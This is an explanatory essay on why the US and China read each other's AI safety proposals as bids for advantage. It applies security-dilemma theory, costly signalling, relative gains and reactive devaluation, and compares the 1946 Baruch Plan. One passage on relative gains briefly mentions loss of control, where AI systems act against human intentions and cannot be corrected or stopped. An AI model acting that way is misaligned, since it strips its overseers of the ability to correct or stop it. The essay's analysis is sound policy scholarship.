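# How the United States and China read each other's AI safety proposals as bids for advantage

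## The security dilemma and three suspicions about AI safety rules

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and people in both countries have called for rules to make those systems safer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Within two days, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026).

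In exchanges like this one, one rival makes a safety proposal and the other asks what the proposer stands to gain. A safety proposal here means any public call by a government, company or group of experts for rules, limits, tests or institutions to reduce the risks of AI. The proposer does sometimes stand to gain a good deal, but the suspicion can also have little basis. International relations scholars have an explanation, older than AI policy, for why it arises in either case.

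### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so both end up worse off even if neither wants conflict. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, started from the fact that states have no higher authority to protect them. Each therefore gathers power for its own safety, the others feel less safe and gather power in turn, and none ever has enough. The British historian Herbert Butterfield, writing at about the same time, emphasized that neither side can see the other's intentions. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and expects its neighbour to know it too, but the neighbour can judge only by its weapons.

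Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. One of his examples is the British navy, which had to be large enough to keep Britain's sea lanes open and so could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the admirals intended. Another is a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one, and if both built, each would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

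In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of such reasoning is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. If the state could withstand that harm, it can wait to see what the rival does; otherwise it will act on the first ambiguous sign.

Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge this, Jervis asks whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether it is better to strike first with the forces both sides have. Where attack has the advantage, even a contented state has to move early. Most European leaders believed before 1914 that attack had the advantage, and this belief did damage even though trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

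The other variable is whether observers can tell a defensive move from an offensive one. Fixed forts keep an army out but cannot invade, whereas mobile heavy artillery is most useful for breaking through another state's forts. If states can buy protection that is clearly defensive, they can make themselves safer without alarming each other, and a state that buys heavy guns gives warning of its plans. Jervis considers this variable more important than the other because an advantage for the defence eases the dilemma, but a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly removes it. The two variables together give four cases.

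| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must behave like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but both sides may still find enough security |
| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors, and an attack gives warning | Doubly stable |

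People disagree about how often observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that many weapons were clearly one or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful than Jervis. He argues that when defence has the advantage, all states tend to buy defensive arms, so buying them does not reassure other states, and only large concessions will. On his account, a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when observers can tell offensive and defensive postures apart and neither has the advantage. The theory of the security dilemma also assumes that both sides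 mainly want to be safe, which is not true of every state.

In AI, believing that a lead, once won, settles the contest is like believing that attack has the advantage in war. President Donald Trump holds a similar view, saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) includes a passage in which Amodei calls the next three to five years the period when AI will matter most geopolitically. Others doubt that a lead would be worth so much. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that can match people across most tasks, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even such systems would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not matter,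 because leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain that power may attack first even if they are mistaken. The situation partly resembles 1914, when leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, except that nobody yet knows whether the belief about AI is wrong.

### From weapons to rules

The second variable carries over more directly. For AI rules, the question is whether a government can tell if a proposed rule protects everyone or holds one country back.

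Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that shows how the security dilemma can extend from weapons to rules. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this logic, any country that objected had shown its guilt. Jervis sees a double failure of empathy here. A state sure of its own innocence assumes that its rival is sure of it too, and so takes the rival's protest as evidence of bad intent. Someone who proposes a limit on dangerous AI can make the same mistake by assuming that everyone who objects plans to build it. The burglary comparison also ignores that a legislature passes a burglary law and police apply it to everyone, while a rule between rival powers usually begins as one rival's draft.

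Some AI rules do fall clearly on one side of the line. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, gives an example on the protective side, a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, which he says Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt. A ban on selling chips to a single country falls on the other side, even when the government imposing it has safety reasons. Limits on computing power, licences for new models, and restrictions on who may use them are harder to place. Their purpose is hard to judge from their wording, and much depends on which country is ahead in which areas.

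This judgement is harder to make about AI than about weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical in function, so inspectors could check compliance only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose changing the second variable through a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems visibly different from civilian ones. This might well reduce the fear of hidden weapons, but it would also let a small group of leaders set standards for everyone else, and a country outside the group would have reason to question their motives. Sheehan adds that without information about the other side's tests and safeguards, leaders in both countries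 will assume that the other has dropped safety in order to race.

### Three suspicions

The suspicion that a safety proposal is a bid for advantage takes three forms, and different facts bear on each.

Freezing a lead means using a limit that applies to everyone to preserve the current ranking of competitors. Suppose developers in country A have 100 units of computing power, developers in country B have 60, and A proposes that neither may grow by more than 10 per cent a year. If both grow at that rate, after five years A has 161 units and B has 97. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap has grown from 40 units to 64. Whether a limit freezes a lead depends on its form. If A had instead proposed a ceiling of 100 units for everyone, B could have caught up.

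There is a precedent in naval arms control. At the 1930 London conference, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength and insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the extra American margin made an attack on Japan possible. Jervis records that American naval officers agreed the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters.

Slowing a competitor means using a rule that burdens the rival more than oneself, or burdens only the rival. Suppose that country A's companies keep their models on their own servers, while country B's companies publish theirs for anyone to download. A proposes a two-year safety review before anybody may publish a model. The proposal names no country, but nearly all of the burden falls on B. If A instead banned the sale of chip-making machines to B, it would be slowing B openly.

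Shaping standards means gaining influence over the body that will later judge everyone, or over its definitions or tests. Suppose B offers to host and fund a world testing institute, and B's draft charter counts a model as safe only if outside researchers can inspect its inner workings. B's companies already meet this definition and A's do not. The charter doesn't require anyone to train models more slowly when it takes effect, but in a few years governments may buy only certified models.

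Only the leading country can be suspected of trying to freeze its lead, and the evidence is where the limit sits and whether the follower may still catch up. Either country can be suspected of trying to slow the other, and the evidence is which side bears the burden. Influence over standards does not change today's gap and would bring an advantage only later, if at all, so the evidence is in seats, voting rules and drafting rights. One text can attract all three charges. The Global Times editorial of September 2026 referred to "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", American hegemony, and the exclusion of China from global governance.

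Such charges sometimes rest on explicit statements. In a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Yet a rule can favour its author and still make AI safer, so showing that a proposal would preserve a lead does not show that the danger is invented.

### What each country has to gain or lose

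*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, described the two countries as having different strengths. The United States leads in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. The United States also has far more of the chips and money that such models require. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Most top American models are closed, meaning that customers pay to use them but don't receive a copy of the model.

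Chinese companies, short of computing power, have worked on efficiency and price. Many release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, draws a similar contrast in China's favor, claiming that Americans treat advanced AI like a bomb and Chinese treat it like a power station.

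Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI, the term mainly means the American limits of October 2022 and 2023 on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. Chan judges that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale computing scarce, and have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025.

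These positions largely determine who gains from each rule. Tighter chip controls cost American chipmakers some sales and deprive Chinese developers of the input they most lack. Restrictions on open-weight models would fall mainly on Chinese companies, as would a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented distillation campaigns, though Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. A low cap on computing power would constrain American companies first. Rules that reward openness would favor China, at least while its companies keep publishing their models.

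### Who speaks for each side

Views differ within each country. In Washington, the president and his departments make policy, and Congress can legislate. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry state official positions, while state-run newspapers such as the Global Times often use harsher language. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) recounts that the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the Global Times went further. Scholars and former officials can speak more freely. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, said in the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Distrust of American companies also extends beyond official statements. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal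 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone.

The essay gave a company's view, and the US government disagreed with it. Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's Commerce Ministry had responded to the essay. But the ministry was probably answering Washington, because the Global Times article she drew on dates the response to several days before the essay came out and says it was about American accusations of distillation.

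*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that several Chinese analysts think the disagreement among Americans hardly matters, because both those who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop aim to contain China. But only those who want to slow down would accept limits on American companies. The analysts' view is stronger on chips, since Amodei asked Washington to keep them from China and American controls already barred the most advanced ones. A reader in Beijing could regard the slowdown as one executive's opinion and the chip restrictions as existing policy.

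## How a government infers motive from a proposal

Governments cannot directly observe what a foreign executive or official wants, so they look at what a rival proposed and infer the motives that could have led to it. A reader in Beijing does this when discounting the American call for a slowdown but taking the chip restrictions seriously. Officials in Washington do the same with Chinese proposals.

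Whether a proposal benefits its author is easy to confuse with whether the author believes in the danger, and both can be true. Outsiders can often work out the benefit from the proposal's terms and from who is ahead, but they cannot observe what the author believes.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a rival who is either sincere or seeking an advantage, it reads:

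P(sincere, given the proposal) = P(proposal, if sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(proposal)

P(proposal) is the chance that the rival makes the proposal, whatever its motive. In a hypothetical example, government B thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival A is sincere, meaning that A mainly wants to reduce the danger, and a 0.7 chance that A mainly wants an advantage. B then sees A do one of three things.

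| What A does | Share of sincere rivals who would do it | Share of advantage-seeking rivals who would do it | B's belief that A is sincere, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a cheap proposal | 90% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Makes a proposal that binds A first | 60% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Packages a proposal with measures against B | 20% | 80% | 0.10 |

Of 100 possible rivals, 30 would be sincere. Of those 30, 27 would make the proposal that is easy to make, and so would 56 of the other 70. A rival that makes it is therefore sincere in 27 of 83 cases, a probability of about 0.33. B started at 0.30, so it has learned almost nothing. The rival is sincere in 18 of 25 cases if it makes the binding proposal, and in 6 of 62 if it offers the package.

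B must also decide whether to accept. Suppose B gains 2 by accepting a sincere proposal, loses 3 by accepting an insincere one, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. If p is the chance that A is sincere, accepting is better than refusing when 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6. Only the binding proposal meets that threshold, so B refuses the non-binding one. This is reasonable given what B knows, but 27 of the 30 sincere rivals would have made the non-binding proposal, and B would have refused them all.

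The threshold depends on B's view of the danger as well as its view of A. If B valued a sincere agreement at 7 instead of 2 because it would prevent a disaster, the threshold would fall to 0.3 and B would accept even the proposal that demands little of A. A government will therefore ask for much more proof of good faith if it doubts the danger.

B can also learn from what A doesn't do. If A could have bound itself first and did not, B's belief that A is sincere should fall from 0.3 to 0.16, because 12 sincere rivals and 63 others would have held back, and 12 out of 75 is 0.16.

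The percentages in the table are B's guesses about how each type of rival behaves, and people can reasonably dispute them. The package lowers B's belief that its rival is sincere because B assumes that a sincere rival, who needs B's cooperation, would avoid provoking it. But some people who sincerely fear advanced AI also think it would be more dangerous in B's hands, and they would propose the package on principle. If 60 per cent of sincere rivals would do so, B's belief that its rival is sincere falls only to 0.24. This matters for interpreting the 2026 American calls to slow frontier AI, some of which came with demands for tighter chip controls.

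The example also shows that a proposal favouring A reveals little about what A believes. A will want to make such a proposal if it seeks advantage, but it may also want to if it is sincere.

American arms control policy late in the Cold War shows why it is hard to infer motive from a proposal's terms. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the superpower talks, describes how the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations kept the language of "strategic stability", an idea associated with the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, but changed its meaning and used it to reshape the nuclear balance in the United States' favour. Earlier American policy had likewise tried to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while leaving American high technology unconstrained. A Soviet analyst could have shown from the terms alone that the United States would benefit, but not whether American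 officials also believed that their version of stability made war less likely.

### Costly signals

The binding proposal changes B's belief because few insincere rivals would make it. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, because an insincere party would lose too much by imitating it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to incur the cost. They can sink costs by bearing them at the outset, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer later, usually from voters at home, if they break their word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which later action can reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

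For AI, a government could sink costs by building a testing centre and opening it to foreign inspectors before asking for anything in return. It could tie its hands with a domestic law that lets courts fine its own developers. But an expensive step reassures a rival only if it would burden an insincere state more than a sincere one. A state that spends heavily on a summit shows that it cares about the summit, perhaps because it hopes to run whatever comes out of it.

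The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model in which two players, each either benign or hostile, choose twice whether to cooperate. Both types get 0 if neither player cooperates and lose 1 if they cooperate and the other does not. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does, while a hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other does.

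The opening round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which sets the stakes. Suppose each player starts with a one-in-three chance of being benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up α in the opening round, whatever the other player does, in the hope of winning 2 in the next by exploiting a trusting partner. The chance of meeting such a partner is one in three, so pretending is worthwhile only if α is below two thirds. Compared with holding back, a benign player who cooperates has a one-in-three chance of gaining α + 2 and a two-in-three chance of losing α, so cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is below 2. When α is between two thirds and 2, benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so each learns what the other is. Kydd concluded that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start, but that the less they trust each other, the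 smaller the opening stakes must be.

Offensive realists, scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other, object that a gesture is either so safe that a hostile state would copy it or so risky that a peaceful state would not dare to make it. In Kydd's model, however, there is always a gesture that a peaceful state would make and a hostile state would not copy.

Yoder and Haynes then tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Across all levels of trust, benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Players also raised their trust more after a costly signal than after a cheap one. But distrust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's model predicts. When players began with a one-in-three chance of a benign partner,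 close to the 0.3 of the worked example, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at the middling stakes where signals should work best. Foreign ministers may behave differently from students playing for small sums, but the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no foreign minister does, and the setting was otherwise about as favourable to cooperation as the experimenters could make it.

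Most public statements about AI safety commit a government to little, so they reveal little about its motives. A government can declare that AI should be safe and benefit humanity without giving anything up, whatever its plans. A voluntary commitment constrains it little if nobody checks compliance. An offer to stop if the rival stops too isn't binding until the rival accepts, so a government that expects a refusal can make the offer, get credit for it, and continue as before.

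The "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 is a documented case of a safety proposal with another purpose. President Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, which would have made arms agreements easier to check. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the proposal because he saw it as a way to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well. Mutual inspection might still have made both countries safer.

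Some scholars give more weight to talk. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which states can reassure each other by keeping up a cooperative public story. This works because a hostile state that talks peacefully has the burden of pursuing its hostile policies in secret. By this reasoning, a friendly statement is more credible from a government that would struggle to hide a contrary policy. This applies unevenly to AI policy, since a country can hardly hide a chip ban but may be able to hide what its laboratories are training.

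### Deals that benefit both sides unequally

Even if B were certain that A believed in the danger, it might refuse a deal that left both better off, because states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) is the best-known statement of this argument. With no authority above them, states cannot be sure that a partner will not later use its gains against them. Grieco concluded that a state will give up even large benefits if it expects its partner to benefit more.

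He expressed this as a formula in which a state's satisfaction with a deal equals its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) gives the example of a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60. If k is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state narrowly accepts the deal. If k is 0.8, the result is −3, and the state rejects the deal even though it would gain 25.

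Lieshout objects that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Lieshout was writing about armies, but the point applies to any shared danger, including loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The more seriously a government takes that danger, the less an unequal bargain should trouble it, whereas two governments that doubt the danger will argue mainly about who gets more.

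Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that the problem of relative gains is serious between two states but showed that it fades as more states take part. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, presented a model in which a state's concern about its rival's gains changes with the constraints it faces and is not a fixed part of its character. The three scholars debated each other in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), where Grieco called Powell's model constructive but incomplete and accused Snidal of assuming the problem away. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

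Snidal agrees with Grieco about the two-state case, and for the United States and China that concession matters more than his main result. Many countries use AI, but only these two are near the lead, so their rivalry is close to the two-state case. A body with many members might reduce the problem, as long as the two countries did not treat every question before it as a contest with each other.

Fearon also argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states can neither promise not to exploit the new balance later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves the present one. Negotiators might therefore get around the problem by compensating the side that gains less. If a testing agreement would help American companies more, for example, China could ask for something in return, such as access to chips. If the two governments cannot agree on the compensation, the obstacle is partly ordinary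 bargaining.

### Agreeing that there should be a standard, but not which one

Bargaining of this kind is hardest to avoid when countries choose a common standard. In his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner studied how states divided the radio spectrum and set rules for broadcasting, telecommunications and satellite observation. He found that states usually saw that cooperation would help, but disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse.

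Suppose two countries need a common safety test for AI models. Without one, each gets a payoff of 1. Under test X, country A gets 5 and country B gets 3. Under test Y, A gets 3 and B gets 5. Both would accept either test rather than have none. But each will push for the test that favours it and can honestly say that its proposal benefits both countries, though B is also right that test X favours A.

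In Krasner's cases, power decided such disputes. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more even, states did create rules, and fought hardest over those that would benefit some more than others. States reopened settled arrangements when new technologies changed who was strong. In AI, this gives a country a reason to hurry an agreement if it is stronger now and to delay one if it expects to be stronger later.

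Fearon thinks Krasner's contrast between choosing a rule and preventing cheating is too sharp, because in nearly every agreement states have to bargain over terms and then enforce them. He adds that the longer states expect a set of rules to last, the more reason they have to hold out for good terms at the start. A country that fights over every seat and definition in a proposed AI organization may therefore be doing so because it expects the organization to matter.

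### When the author's name changes the verdict

This section has so far assumed that B weighs the evidence carefully, but people also tend to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named this tendency reactive devaluation in 1988. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers, varying only its supposed author. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents said that it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to a group of unspecified policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

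Compared with attributing the proposal to neutral analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised support by 10 percentage points and attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36. Some of that drop is reasonable, because a pedestrian who cannot judge the details of a missile treaty may suppose that Gorbachev knows something about the terms that she does not and would not propose terms that hurt his own country. The experiment cannot separate this inference from dislike of the source.

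*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies on people with much more at stake. In one, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians than when they believed it came from their own government. In another, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

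The distrusted side could also be domestic. Jewish "hawks", who favoured a hard line, thought a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. An American who distrusts AI companies may read a proposal from one of them much as a Chinese official would. The remaining study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. Readers could easily do this with AI proposals, because there is no agreed test for words such as "safe", "responsible" and "inclusive".

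In the worked example, reactive devaluation makes B count its distrust twice. B's starting figure of 0.3 already reflects its suspicion of A. If B also values the terms less because A wrote them, so that a sincere agreement seems worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold for accepting rises from 0.6 to 0.75. B then rejects the binding proposal, at 0.72, as well.

### The bad-faith model

A bad-faith model is a fixed belief that a rival is hostile, so that even its concessions look like tricks or signs of weakness. The political scientist Ole Holsti described it in a 1962 study of the public statements of Dulles, the Secretary of State who backed Open Skies. When Soviet behaviour became less hostile, Dulles attributed the change to Soviet weakness and kept his opinion of the Soviet Union's character. His June 1955 memo, which Fearon quotes, fits this pattern. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy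 could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Someone who reasons this way sees a Soviet concession as a sign that the pressure is working and a reason to keep it up.

Bayes' rule shows why evidence cannot change a belief held with certainty. If B puts the chance that A is sincere at exactly zero, it stays at zero whatever A does, because the rule multiplies that starting chance by the likelihood of the evidence. B's belief can also stay at the original 0.3. Suppose B decides that a hostile rival would bind itself just as often as a sincere one, 60 per cent of the time, either to lull B or because it had no choice. The binding proposal then leaves B's belief at 0.3, and so will every later concession for which B has an equally good hostile explanation.

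Evidence can still overcome deep distrust, by contrast. If B starts at 0.01 but keeps the original estimates of 60 and 10 per cent, one binding proposal raises its belief to only 0.06. A second raises it to 0.27 and a third to 0.69, which is above the original threshold for accepting. The three proposals must be separate pieces of evidence, and A has to keep making sacrifices while B refuses, which few governments could defend at home.

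In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) found something close to the bad-faith model in the American public. They ran two survey experiments about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals changed some minds, but mostly those of people who needed the least reassurance, so opinion became more divided. Citizens gave the same act more or less weight depending on what they already believed about the world. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know its audience before it can reassure it. Officials judging an AI proposal may behave differently from members of the public judging a nuclear agreement, though nothing in these experiments suggests that expertise would make them less influenced by their prior beliefs.

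## Two earlier cases: the Baruch Plan and the ozone treaty

A government that rejects a rival's proposal rarely learns whether its suspicions were right, because the evidence is in the rival's files. Historians have since read many of those files for two earlier proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union called it a cover for the American atomic monopoly. Forty years later the United States pushed for limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and European manufacturers suspected that the American company DuPont would profit from them. Both suspicions were partly right, but the Baruch Plan failed and the ozone treaty succeeded.

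### The American plan of 1946

In December 1945, four months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States was still the only country with the bomb. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out an American position. The committee relied on consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

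The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 held that inspectors could not keep atomic energy peaceful while states ran their own uranium mines and plants that could be used to make bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the report's plan for a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own all the raw material and carry out all the dangerous work. States could still run power stations. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be left with most of them if the system collapsed.

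Such a system would have made it much easier to tell peaceful activity from preparations for war, which Jervis considers the best cure for a security dilemma. If only the Authority may lawfully run dangerous plants, a dangerous plant run by anyone else is a clear warning.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch made enforcement central. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and said that no country should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape it. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the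 committee had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. Both plans called for eliminating atomic weapons, but with the steps in nearly opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
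| **Checking** | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Two committees under the Security Council, one to exchange information and one to oversee compliance |
| **Punishment** | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

### Why each side rejected the other's order

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Baruch left a later charter to define when each stage was complete, and he made the American contribution subject to "our constitutional processes", so Congress could still have refused. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have stopped partway after giving up little. The offer was a weak costly signal because the United States would have made its large sacrifices only at the last stage.

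Soviet officials also had reasons to fear inspection itself. Inspectors would have revealed the locations of atomic plants, making them easier to attack, and in the late 1940s several American generals and writers openly favoured striking the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb. Moscow also did not expect inspection to be neutral, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling body would be "in reality, probably… American". In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, combined these complaints at the UN General Assembly, calling the plan an attempt "to protect, in a veiled form, the monopolistic position of the United States" (*Forty-second Plenary Meeting*, 1946).

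Some of this hostility may have been reactive devaluation, but a member of Truman's own cabinet read the terms the same way. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Washington read Gromyko's plan as a demand for one-sided disarmament. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it was relying on them to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Once the bombs were gone, it would have had to trust Soviet law to punish Soviet violations. *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 report in the Otago Daily Times, made the common criticism that the ban came without inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely. According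 to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko answered that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

Two countries can want the same result and still reject each other's plan for reaching it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and the Soviet Union would each gain 4 from a finished system of control. Under the American order, the Soviet Union loses 3 if it reveals its secrets and the United States then quits. If q is the chance that the United States sees the plan through, the Soviet Union gains from joining only when 4q − 3(1 − q) > 0, so q must be above 43 per cent. Under the Soviet order, the United States loses 6 if it destroys its bombs and the Soviet Union then keeps inspectors out. By the same calculation, the chance that the Soviet Union lets them in must be above 60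 per cent. If each country thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will keep its word, both refuse.

Splitting the exchange into small matched steps would reduce the risk at each step. This was hard in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to give up. The United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union could not make a mine's location secret again after disclosing it.

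In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report concluded that any system had to include a ban on atomic weapons, but that a ban alone would not be enough. Gromyko relayed these conclusions to Moscow in a telegram now in the archive of the Wilson Center (1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was never adopted.

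### What historians have found about motives

Stalin almost certainly did not want the agreement he said he wanted. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes papers from his personal files, doubts that he thought a deal possible or even desirable. The papers record one concession he made, in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Skobel'tsyn had warned a few weeks earlier that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so Stalin may have made the concession mainly to improve appearances. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either.

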